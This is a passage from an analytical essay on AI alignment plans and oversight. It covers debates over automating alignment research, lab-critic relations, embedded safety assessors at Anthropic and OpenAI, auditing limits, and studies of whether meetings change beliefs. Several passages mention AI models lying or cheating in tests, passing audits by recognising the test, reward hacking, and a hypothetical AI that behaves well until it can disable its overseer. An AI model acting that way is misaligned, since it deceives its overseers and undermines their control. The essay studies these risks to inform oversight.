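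Christiano objected that the same argument would count against nearly all alignment research by humans, which he thought only partly fair. He added that its conclusion didn't depend on how good the reviewers were, though their skill was surely what mattered most. Wentworth agreed that they had found a crux. Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal, but was optimistic about reviewers with AI assistance. He pointed out that they wouldn't need to accept every good proposal, since more computing power would produce others.

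Researchers could largely settle this by giving experts a mixture of sound and flawed alignment papers, some of them written by a model trained to deceive reviewers, and counting how many flawed ones the experts miss. If the number falls close to zero as the experts get more time and better AI assistance, Leike's optimism is justified. If it stays high, Wentworth is right for practical purposes. Related results presented at the London workshop in March 2026 are mixed. They concern debate, a method of assisting a judge by having two AI models argue opposite sides. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* records that Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's biases. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind found that it can make it harder for a model to manipulate an AI judge during training.

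OpenAI expected fairly narrow systems to be enough for alignment research and easier to align than general ones, so a model could be useful before it was dangerous. It listed as a limitation of the plan that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous. Leike's example of a safe and useful assistant was a program that proves theorems. Akash Wasil, who spent about a week on *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), replied that people would still have to find the right questions and turn them into mathematics before such a program could help. Christiano said Yudkowsky was confident that any AI clever enough to help would also be trying to kill us, a view Christiano had never found compelling.

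The disagreement depends on whether models become useful for alignment research before they become uncontrollable, and part of the answer is now known. By January 2026, AI was writing almost all the code for Anthropic's alignment research, and no catastrophe had happened first. Models had become useful before they became uncontrollable, which supports OpenAI's position. But they had not become safe. Several leading models of early 2025 lied or cheated in tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026.

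OpenAI's plan depends on an unstated assumption that the AI assistant's help will go to alignment. An assistant that can do alignment research can probably also make AI more powerful, and Wasil expected companies to use it mainly for that. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and thought competition would worsen the imbalance. As *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* points out, Leike had conceded in March 2022 that a system close to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

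Leike replied that progress in AI depends mostly on computing power, while alignment still had to work out its basic concepts, so research assistance would help alignment more. He also thought it easier to ask for more computing power than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about. Wasil was not persuaded, because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and so might be easier to automate. They disagreed about what the technology would do and what the company would do with it. Controlled comparisons of how much AI speeds up each kind of research would help answer the first question. The best evidence on the second would be figures on how a lab divides its computing power, or a documented case in which it delayed a stronger model because alignment work had fallen behind.

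**Progress will be fairly smooth.** If a new model is suddenly very different from the last one, lessons from the old model may not apply. OpenAI acknowledged this too, and Wasil called whether progress will be smooth one of the most important things to find out. In their Slack debate, Christiano and Alfour discussed what a convincing warning would look like. Christiano described an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI that cheats. As the AI becomes more capable, it behaves well until it can disable the overseer, then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He thought this result would persuade the big labs to slow down. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade anyone, and expected a real system to wait until it was strong enough to succeed.

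In the comments on MIRI's challenge, Leike welcomed the criticism. He explained his reasons in more detail in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and accepted that the burden of proof always lies on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. By July 2023 the plan had become a much larger project. Leike said in the AXRP episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that OpenAI would commit 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to solving superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. He left the company in 2024.

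### The same method applied to a 2026 plan

Many researchers have become more hopeful since then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes one, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Another, David Dalrymple, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. An argument's assumptions are worth writing down when people change careers because of it.

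Leike, who now works at Anthropic, describes much the same goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) as he did in 2022. He argues that researchers need not align a superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He published the essay on his own blog, so a critic can hold him to it but can't treat it as a commitment by Anthropic.

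Leike assumes that researchers can measure how well aligned a model is. His best measure is an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025. A model may, however, behave well because it recognises the test. Leike replies that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 particularly aware of tests, and that the final model was less aware and better behaved. He suspects that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress.

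Other critics doubt that a score can capture what matters. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued for making this kind of research measurable. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Leike's plan depends on the narrower question of whether a model that passes the audits will still behave once it is cleverer than its auditors. Labs could test this by publishing, before each release, how often they expect the model to misbehave in real use, then comparing the forecast with what happens. If the forecasts become less accurate as models get stronger, the audits are losing their value.

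Leike also assumes that people will be able to read and judge the work of a human-level AI researcher. A commenter objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Such errors could lie anywhere in the research, since even routine coding involves many small judgments. Leike agreed that this was a worry but expected humans to keep reviewing the important results for some time. At the London workshop, Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK institute similarly warned of plausible errors that neither people nor other AI agents can easily detect. A lab could gauge the problem by asking outside teams to redo a sample of its automated research without AI, then counting the mistakes that every model had missed.

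Some evidence already supports Leike. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents devise ways to train common failures such as deception and flattery out of a model. The best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents had a score to improve. Critics of the plan worry most about hard tasks without a clear measure of success, and Leike concedes that his team made little progress on those in 2025. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an assessment of the field, similarly finds that models have become better aligned on several measures, but not enough to match the rising stakes.

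The recent debate also gives some support to Conjecture's belief that published arguments accumulate. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) takes up Leike's goal from 2022 and classifies the ways it could fail, starting with evaluation problems that would arise even if the AI were not working against anyone. A critic in 2026 can build on that classification.

### Vague plans and unusable criticism

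Some researchers doubt that the labs have any plan specific enough to criticise. The companies mostly intend to build a model, see what goes wrong and fix it. Much of engineering works this way, but the approach leaves critics little to refute. Even the 13-point reply to MIRI included the complaint that OpenAI's proposal was "just a meta-plan". Criticism is also difficult because many alignment methods work on today's models, so anyone who expects them to fail later has to argue by analogy.

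However, a lab that relies on trial and error still assumes that failures will show up while they are small, that someone will notice them, and that the company will then stop. Critics can ask for the evidence behind each assumption. They can also criticise what a plan leaves out, as Wasil did. He listed six things that had to go right for OpenAI's plan to succeed and found that the company had dealt adequately with only one, building the assistant. OpenAI had said nothing about how to decide when a more powerful assistant was safe to build, which is a serious gap. Some of his other demands were less fair. For example, he criticised OpenAI for not explaining how humanity should decide what future it wants, which is a lot to ask of an alignment team's blog post.

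Outsiders also have more to work with than they did in 2022, when people at Anthropic felt unable to join a debate even though they could have vetoed the transcript. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is a public adaptation of a document he wrote for his colleagues at the company.

Lab staff, for their part, complain that they can't use much of the theoretical criticism they receive. At the London workshop, Shah called on theorists to address something practitioners care about, make testable predictions, offer concrete solutions, and consider computing costs and how hard an idea is to implement.

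Shah was speaking about alignment theory in general, but most of his conditions suit critiques too. Wentworth's counting argument does not yet meet the condition about prediction, because it gives no estimate of how often reviewers will be fooled. The experiment with planted flaws would meet it, since it yields a number and a lab could run a small version cheaply. The demand for solutions goes too far. Finding a flaw is useful even without a fix, just as a bridge inspector's report of a crack is useful without a repair plan, and critics who had to solve alignment first would be unable to publish.

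One reason to hold a meeting, rather than write a critique alone as Wasil did, is that a live exchange clears up misunderstandings quickly. Alfour at first doubted that an AI supervisor could judge plans more dangerous than any it had seen in training. Christiano explained that in his version the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same model and learn from the same data, and asked why only the planner should be able to cope with new situations. Alfour's main worry turned out to be that even a well-aligned model could become part of a larger system of models and tools that nobody had aligned. That might have taken months to emerge in separate essays. Lab staff also know which experiments are practical and which would stall a training run, so they can help a critic turn an objection into a test that someone will carry out.

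## The case for keeping companies at a distance

A critic who relies on lab staff to help design a test may become reluctant to offend them. Some people see this as a reason to avoid all such contact, and hold their own meetings without the companies. Others accept that outsiders have to see inside a lab, but want written terms on what outsiders may see and publish, so that access doesn't depend on staying friendly with staff.

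### Meeting without the companies

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to discuss AI. The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the industry. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, a summary of a report in The Verge, describes a group of progressive activists, union representatives, supporters of Donald Trump and AI safety advocates. The guests reportedly did not learn who else was coming until they arrived. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for the conservative programme War Room, was surprised by the range of opinion but said people quickly agreed on the main safety concerns.

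The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, later released by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its five principles are about keeping people at the centre of AI development and preventing the technology from concentrating too much power. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it. So did Ralph Nader, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, who probably disagree on most other issues.

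The institute's leaders contrasted the meeting with a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, which major technology executives attended. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. This time the institute wanted to hear from civil society groups that say they already feel AI's disruptive effects.

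Leaving the companies out seems to suit a declaration of principles. A teachers' union can object to concentrated power without knowing how a lab trains its models, and company representatives might have softened the wording. But the same 90 people would have struggled to assess a lab's alignment proposal with nobody there to answer questions about it. Excluding the companies also didn't make the discussion more open. The public can read the declaration and see who signed it, but knows about as little of what people said in New Orleans as it would of what they said at a private dinner with lab staff.

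Critics can also make their case without meeting company staff. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. These charges required no inside access. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including that of Max Tegmark, who had helped to organise the New Orleans meeting.

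People from the Center for AI Safety attended FAR.AI's 2023 workshop alongside Anthropic staff, so such contact evidently doesn't silence everyone.

### The fear of alienating the labs

Richard Ngo thinks closeness to AI companies silenced many alignment researchers, himself included. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left. In *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026), he argued that people who joined the labs to make AI safer did much of the work that made it powerful. His main example is ChatGPT. Researchers who cared about alignment developed OpenAI's method of training on human feedback. Others worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they expected a model that could look things up to be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of both projects, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo calls this tendency to bring about the opposite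 of one's stated goal "pessimization".

Ngo blames it partly on arguments nobody could test. Almost any project looks worthwhile compared with an imagined world where someone less careful did it. Colleagues could have challenged this reasoning, but Ngo thinks "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a habit of assuming good faith held them back. As a result, the field never openly established who was fooling themselves and who was lying.

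Ngo's best evidence comes from his own behaviour. While writing the essay, he discovered that he had once downvoted a post by Adam Shimi on this subject, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls accepting Sam Altman's claim that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. He stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add computing power.

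Ngo has less evidence when he writes about other people. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Paul Christiano from the time Christiano worked there, and thinks this silence lent the company credibility it hadn't earned. That may be true, but people have many reasons for not criticizing an employer publicly. Ngo also accused Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, of being unwilling to hold back even an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew the accusation after one commenter replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. It is easy to make such mistakes when judging a company's decisions from outside, though public comments quickly corrected this one.

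*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an earlier criticism of the concept, argues that most of Ngo's examples from activist movements need no special explanation. If that is right, the alignment researchers may simply have misjudged what their work would lead to, and more distance from the labs would not necessarily have improved their judgement.

Ngo wants at least a few researchers to become emotionally, socially and financially independent of the existing field. He asks people to publish the beliefs their major decisions depend on and to admit it when events prove them wrong. For example, if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, Anthropic's employees and critics could have responded when the company began advancing them. Ngo also suggests that, when choosing whom to work for, fund or associate with, people consider who is willing to discuss past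 mistakes honestly. He is mostly writing about employees, whose salaries tie them to a company much more strongly than a workshop invitation would, although weaker ties can bias judgement too.

### What staying outside costs

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said that people get almost no credit for what they choose not to do. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem as a person would on paper. The group wrote nothing about these ideas and continued its theoretical research. Kulveit thinks pursuing them might have made its members famous or rich. The group had trouble keeping people and finding money until its funding improved in 2026.

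Working at an AI company can also bring attention. Many people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about the risks. Kulveit pointed out that someone with even better foresight would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would have noticed. He added that Ngo owed part of his own audience to having worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo agreed and said this should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice. But he expects that communities which give people credit for turning down such jobs will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small.

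Other commenters disagreed about how badly outsiders fare. One complained that former lab employees get invited onto podcasts and to give talks while theorists such as Scott Garrabrant rarely do, and suggested that organisers stop inviting people who have left the labs. Habryka, who organises private retreats, answered that he was already much more likely to invite Garrabrant. Another commenter listed well-known people who had never worked at a lab, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ryan Greenblatt, and someone replied that the public doesn't regard most such people as experts. These impressions come from a single online forum, but they suggest that a researcher can stay outside and still be respected by others who worry about AI, though they may find it harder to reach anyone else.

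A former DeepMind employee, who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018, described in a comment how the company managed what researchers said about existential risk. Researchers who were asked about it were supposed to call such talk alarmist, compare it to science fiction and turn the conversation to medicine or the climate. They could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of persuasion inside the company, helped by the arrival of safety researchers such as Rohin Shah. This supports Ngo's claim about fear, especially as the former employee still felt too cautious to say much more. But people inside DeepMind got the policy changed, and an outsider who heard only the approved answer might not have known there was a policy to object to.

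Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge), gave the most detailed reply. He said that parts of the argument could make him rethink his career if Ngo developed them further. He wanted a fuller account of the benefits of alignment work at the labs, which Ngo seemed to assume were close to zero. He also thought that Anthropic's leaders generally responded to good arguments, and that better evidence of risk would therefore achieve more than pressure. Ngo doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened without the labs' alignment work, and cared more about whether people's reasoning was easy to corrupt.

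Ngo, one of the strongest advocates of independence from the labs, had several long exchanges with Marks, a lab employee who disagreed with him. Ngo then proposed a private conversation, writing that talking in person would probably be more productive, and Marks agreed.

### Putting access in writing

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who gets employee-like access to a lab under agreed terms. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on such assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

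Anthropic and OpenAI had both worked with outside testers before. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But a tester who receives only a model can't see how the company trained it or how employees use it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

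OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has made many of its terms public, and these can usefully be compared with METR's at Anthropic. Reuters, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's access. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's.

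| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Information | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, though Anthropic may share some architecture details after internal approval. | Material on four agreed claims, for specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. |
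| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo may suggest names |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. |

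The most important difference is in the rules for conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

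In this respect the written terms are stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which would let a dinner guest repeat a worrying remark without naming the speaker. An anxious employee might well prefer to talk at a dinner. But Apollo, unlike a dinner guest, can check some of what people say, because it can examine training data and question unfinished versions of a model.

OpenAI's other assessors have narrower or less clearly defined jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training. According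 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Goodfire therefore looks more like a collaborator than an inspector. OpenAI may ask assessors to delay publication, and its protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Several researchers said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that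 assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The blogger thezvi thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable investigations but had not kept the promise, which seems fair.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the highest of its three tiers of access for evaluators, comes much closer to employee-like access, but no other organisation has it yet. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where an evaluator carries out a narrow review and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval.

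### What a company can still refuse

A lab chooses its assessors, negotiates their terms and can decline to have any. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank can't turn its examiners away.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) described this weakness in *Frontier AI Auditing* months before either agreement. They found that labs usually granted outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that companies could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what was made public. They recommended standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and labs. The contributors included staff of METR,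 Apollo and Transluce, all of which have since signed agreements with more of the terms public.

They also wanted other ways to pay for audits. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consultancy it has also engaged as an evaluator, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A month later, Anthropic listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture has many other clients and may well judge fairly, but a partnership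 of this size gives it a reason not to upset Anthropic.

Auditors are limited by what they can verify, as well as by money and consent. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

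Outside teams are also small. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More access would have helped less than it seems without more people and time.

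Even with these limits, formal reviews leave a record that readers can check. METR (2026) published its assessment of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. It then released an updated version of the assessment, documented the differences, and said which changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Some outsiders can gain access without a lab's permission. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, even if it is on bad terms with the other side. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less hostile route, in which governments require an audit before buying a company's AI systems. Neither method gives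 assessors a permanent place inside a lab. OpenAI's pilots are also temporary, and the company can decline to renew them if it dislikes what Apollo or Transluce finds.

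## Whether meetings change beliefs or company conduct

People who want more contact between labs and outsiders expect lab staff to take risks more seriously after meeting their critics, while those who want less expect the critics to go easier on the labs. Both sides believe that contact changes people, but neither has much direct evidence.

A meeting could change participants' beliefs, lead them to work together, produce a public statement or change what a company does. Showing that beliefs changed requires asking participants for their views, preferably as probabilities, before the meeting and again some months later. A new collaboration is easier to observe because it produces papers or code, though the researchers might have worked together without the meeting. A public statement is also easy to observe, but people often sign statements they already agreed with, so a signature doesn't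 show that the meeting changed their beliefs.

A meeting's effect on company decisions is the hardest to trace. Good evidence would include a record of what the company intended before the meeting, a later decision that departed from those intentions, and testimony from someone involved that the meeting caused the change. Outsiders almost never see a company's earlier intentions. A change in participants' beliefs doesn't show that the company changed its conduct, because many participants have little say over what their employers do.

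### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the most thorough test of whether discussion changes minds about AI risk. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project and its 22 participants.

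The 11 sceptics came from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The organisers picked people who had given good reasons for their forecasts and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. The organisers expected each concerned participant to put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. They defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

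The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously. Both groups then debated on a private online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, both more than anyone could spend in discussion at a two-day workshop.

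The participants' forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. Only one of the six cited something they seem to have learned from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Someone who compared only the medians might have attributed the drop to the discussions rather than the news.

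Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with how well the concerned group understood them, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics' understanding. Some people still felt misunderstood, and a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks. But meetings that only help each side understand the other will probably leave much of this disagreement in place.

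### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events that might happen by 2030. For each of the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

Someone's current estimate of a risk must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning whether an event happened, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a person puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever reaching 1%. A survey that records only changes of several percentage points would therefore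 miss nearly all changes in sceptics' estimates, even if those estimates double.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and several more years of progress without one would make the concerned group less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, in the typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

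Different evidence would also have changed each side's mind. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Presenting excellent new alignment results at a meeting might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

Much of the remaining gap came from longer-term expectations. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent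 species has often been fatal for others. A single result presented at a workshop is unlikely to settle such a disagreement.

For both groups, another highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat this as a sign that their peers have learned something important, though some may just want to fit in. Either way, persuading one respected member of a group could do more than presenting the same argument to everyone in it. It would be worth asking these 22 people again now, because the sceptics had said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration.

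Lab staff differ from these participants in ways that could make them easier or harder to persuade. The organisers chose people because they disagreed sharply about whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe at all. Safety staff at a lab and their outside critics often agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether a particular plan will work, so an experiment might bring them together sooner. But lab staff have salaries, shares and colleagues to consider, while most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no obvious stake in the answer. The report on the study uses aliases, so some of the concerned participants may have worked at labs. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to delay a model, so it can't show whether people who change their forecasts would also change their decisions.

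### Audiences and strangers

People who are new to the subject seem to change their beliefs more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might kill everyone, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys from 89 of the roughly 180 audience members. Their average estimate of the risk from AI development without outside intervention rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

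The speaker helped write the study, and the audience answered right after his talk, so some of the increase may have been politeness or a passing impression. Ten experts are also too few to prove much. Still, guests at an Alignment Workshop are much more like those ten than like the newcomers, which is a reason to expect smaller changes there.

Trust is different from agreement, and psychologists have studied it for much longer. In 1954 Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but contact accounted for only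 about 4% of the variation in prejudice. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect, although contact seemed to help even without them.

Most of these studies were not experiments, and tolerant people may seek out more contact. But Pettigrew and Tropp found that the correlation was stronger, at −0.28, where participants had no choice about the contact, and stronger still in true experiments, at about −0.34. They were less able to rule out that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Most of their checks were reassuring, but one that adjusted for missing small studies left almost no overall effect.

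Paluck and colleagues (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, applied a much stricter standard, keeping only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began. Just 27 qualified. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and 24 of 27 comparisons showed a reduction. But effects tended to be smaller in the larger experiments, and the average was 0.016, or practically zero, in the three studies whose researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. Few of the experiments involved adults over 25, and none of those on race or ethnicity did.

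In one of those three studies, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes for 16 weeks, some in mixed classes and others only with their own group. Prejudice didn't change, but men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the separate ones, apparently because the separate classes had increased discrimination. Conduct can therefore change when attitudes don't, and organisers who measure only one may miss a change in the other.

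This research applies only loosely to lab staff and their critics, who are mostly adults with similar training and often know each other. Their status is also unequal, because one side controls access to the models. At most, the studies make it plausible that working together on a shared problem makes the two sides somewhat friendlier. They don't show that friendlier critics get a lab to change its plans, or that friendliness makes people worse critics.

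### Pugwash and Asilomar

Supporters of private meetings often cite the Pugwash Conferences, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for their work against nuclear weapons. One Pugwash idea is unusually easy to trace. In September 1962, at a conference in London, American and Soviet scientists discussed sealed automatic stations that could record underground nuclear tests and so reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept a few such stations on Soviet territory.

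This is good evidence that an idea from an unofficial meeting reached the top of a government within months, but much weaker evidence that the meeting produced a treaty. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so their 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests, which the stations were mainly meant to detect. The Cuban missile crisis, which came between the conference and the letter, also gave both leaders a powerful reason to negotiate. Some of the scientists were also advising their governments and might have passed on the same proposal without going to London.

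The effects of the 1975 Asilomar conference are easier to separate from other influences, because the scientists published their position beforehand. In July 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues wrote an open letter asking researchers to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the hazards better. They also asked the National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. The Institutes established the committee that autumn. At the conference, in February 1975, participants recommended resuming most of the work, with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the Institutes issued guidelines based on the same principle.

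The conference therefore didn't cause the pause or the creation of the committee, which both came before it, but it did much to shape the content of the rules. The Institutes would probably have issued guidelines anyway, but participants at Asilomar worked out in some detail how to match safeguards to risks, and that approach reappeared in the official text. Crediting a workshop with a change in a lab's safety policy would require similar evidence, namely a specific proposal that was missing from the old policy, came up at the meeting and appears in the new one.

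Both cases are also famous because visible results followed. Many other conferences on dangerous technologies probably ended with good intentions and no visible result, and few people write histories of those. A fair estimate of what meetings achieve would have to include them.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

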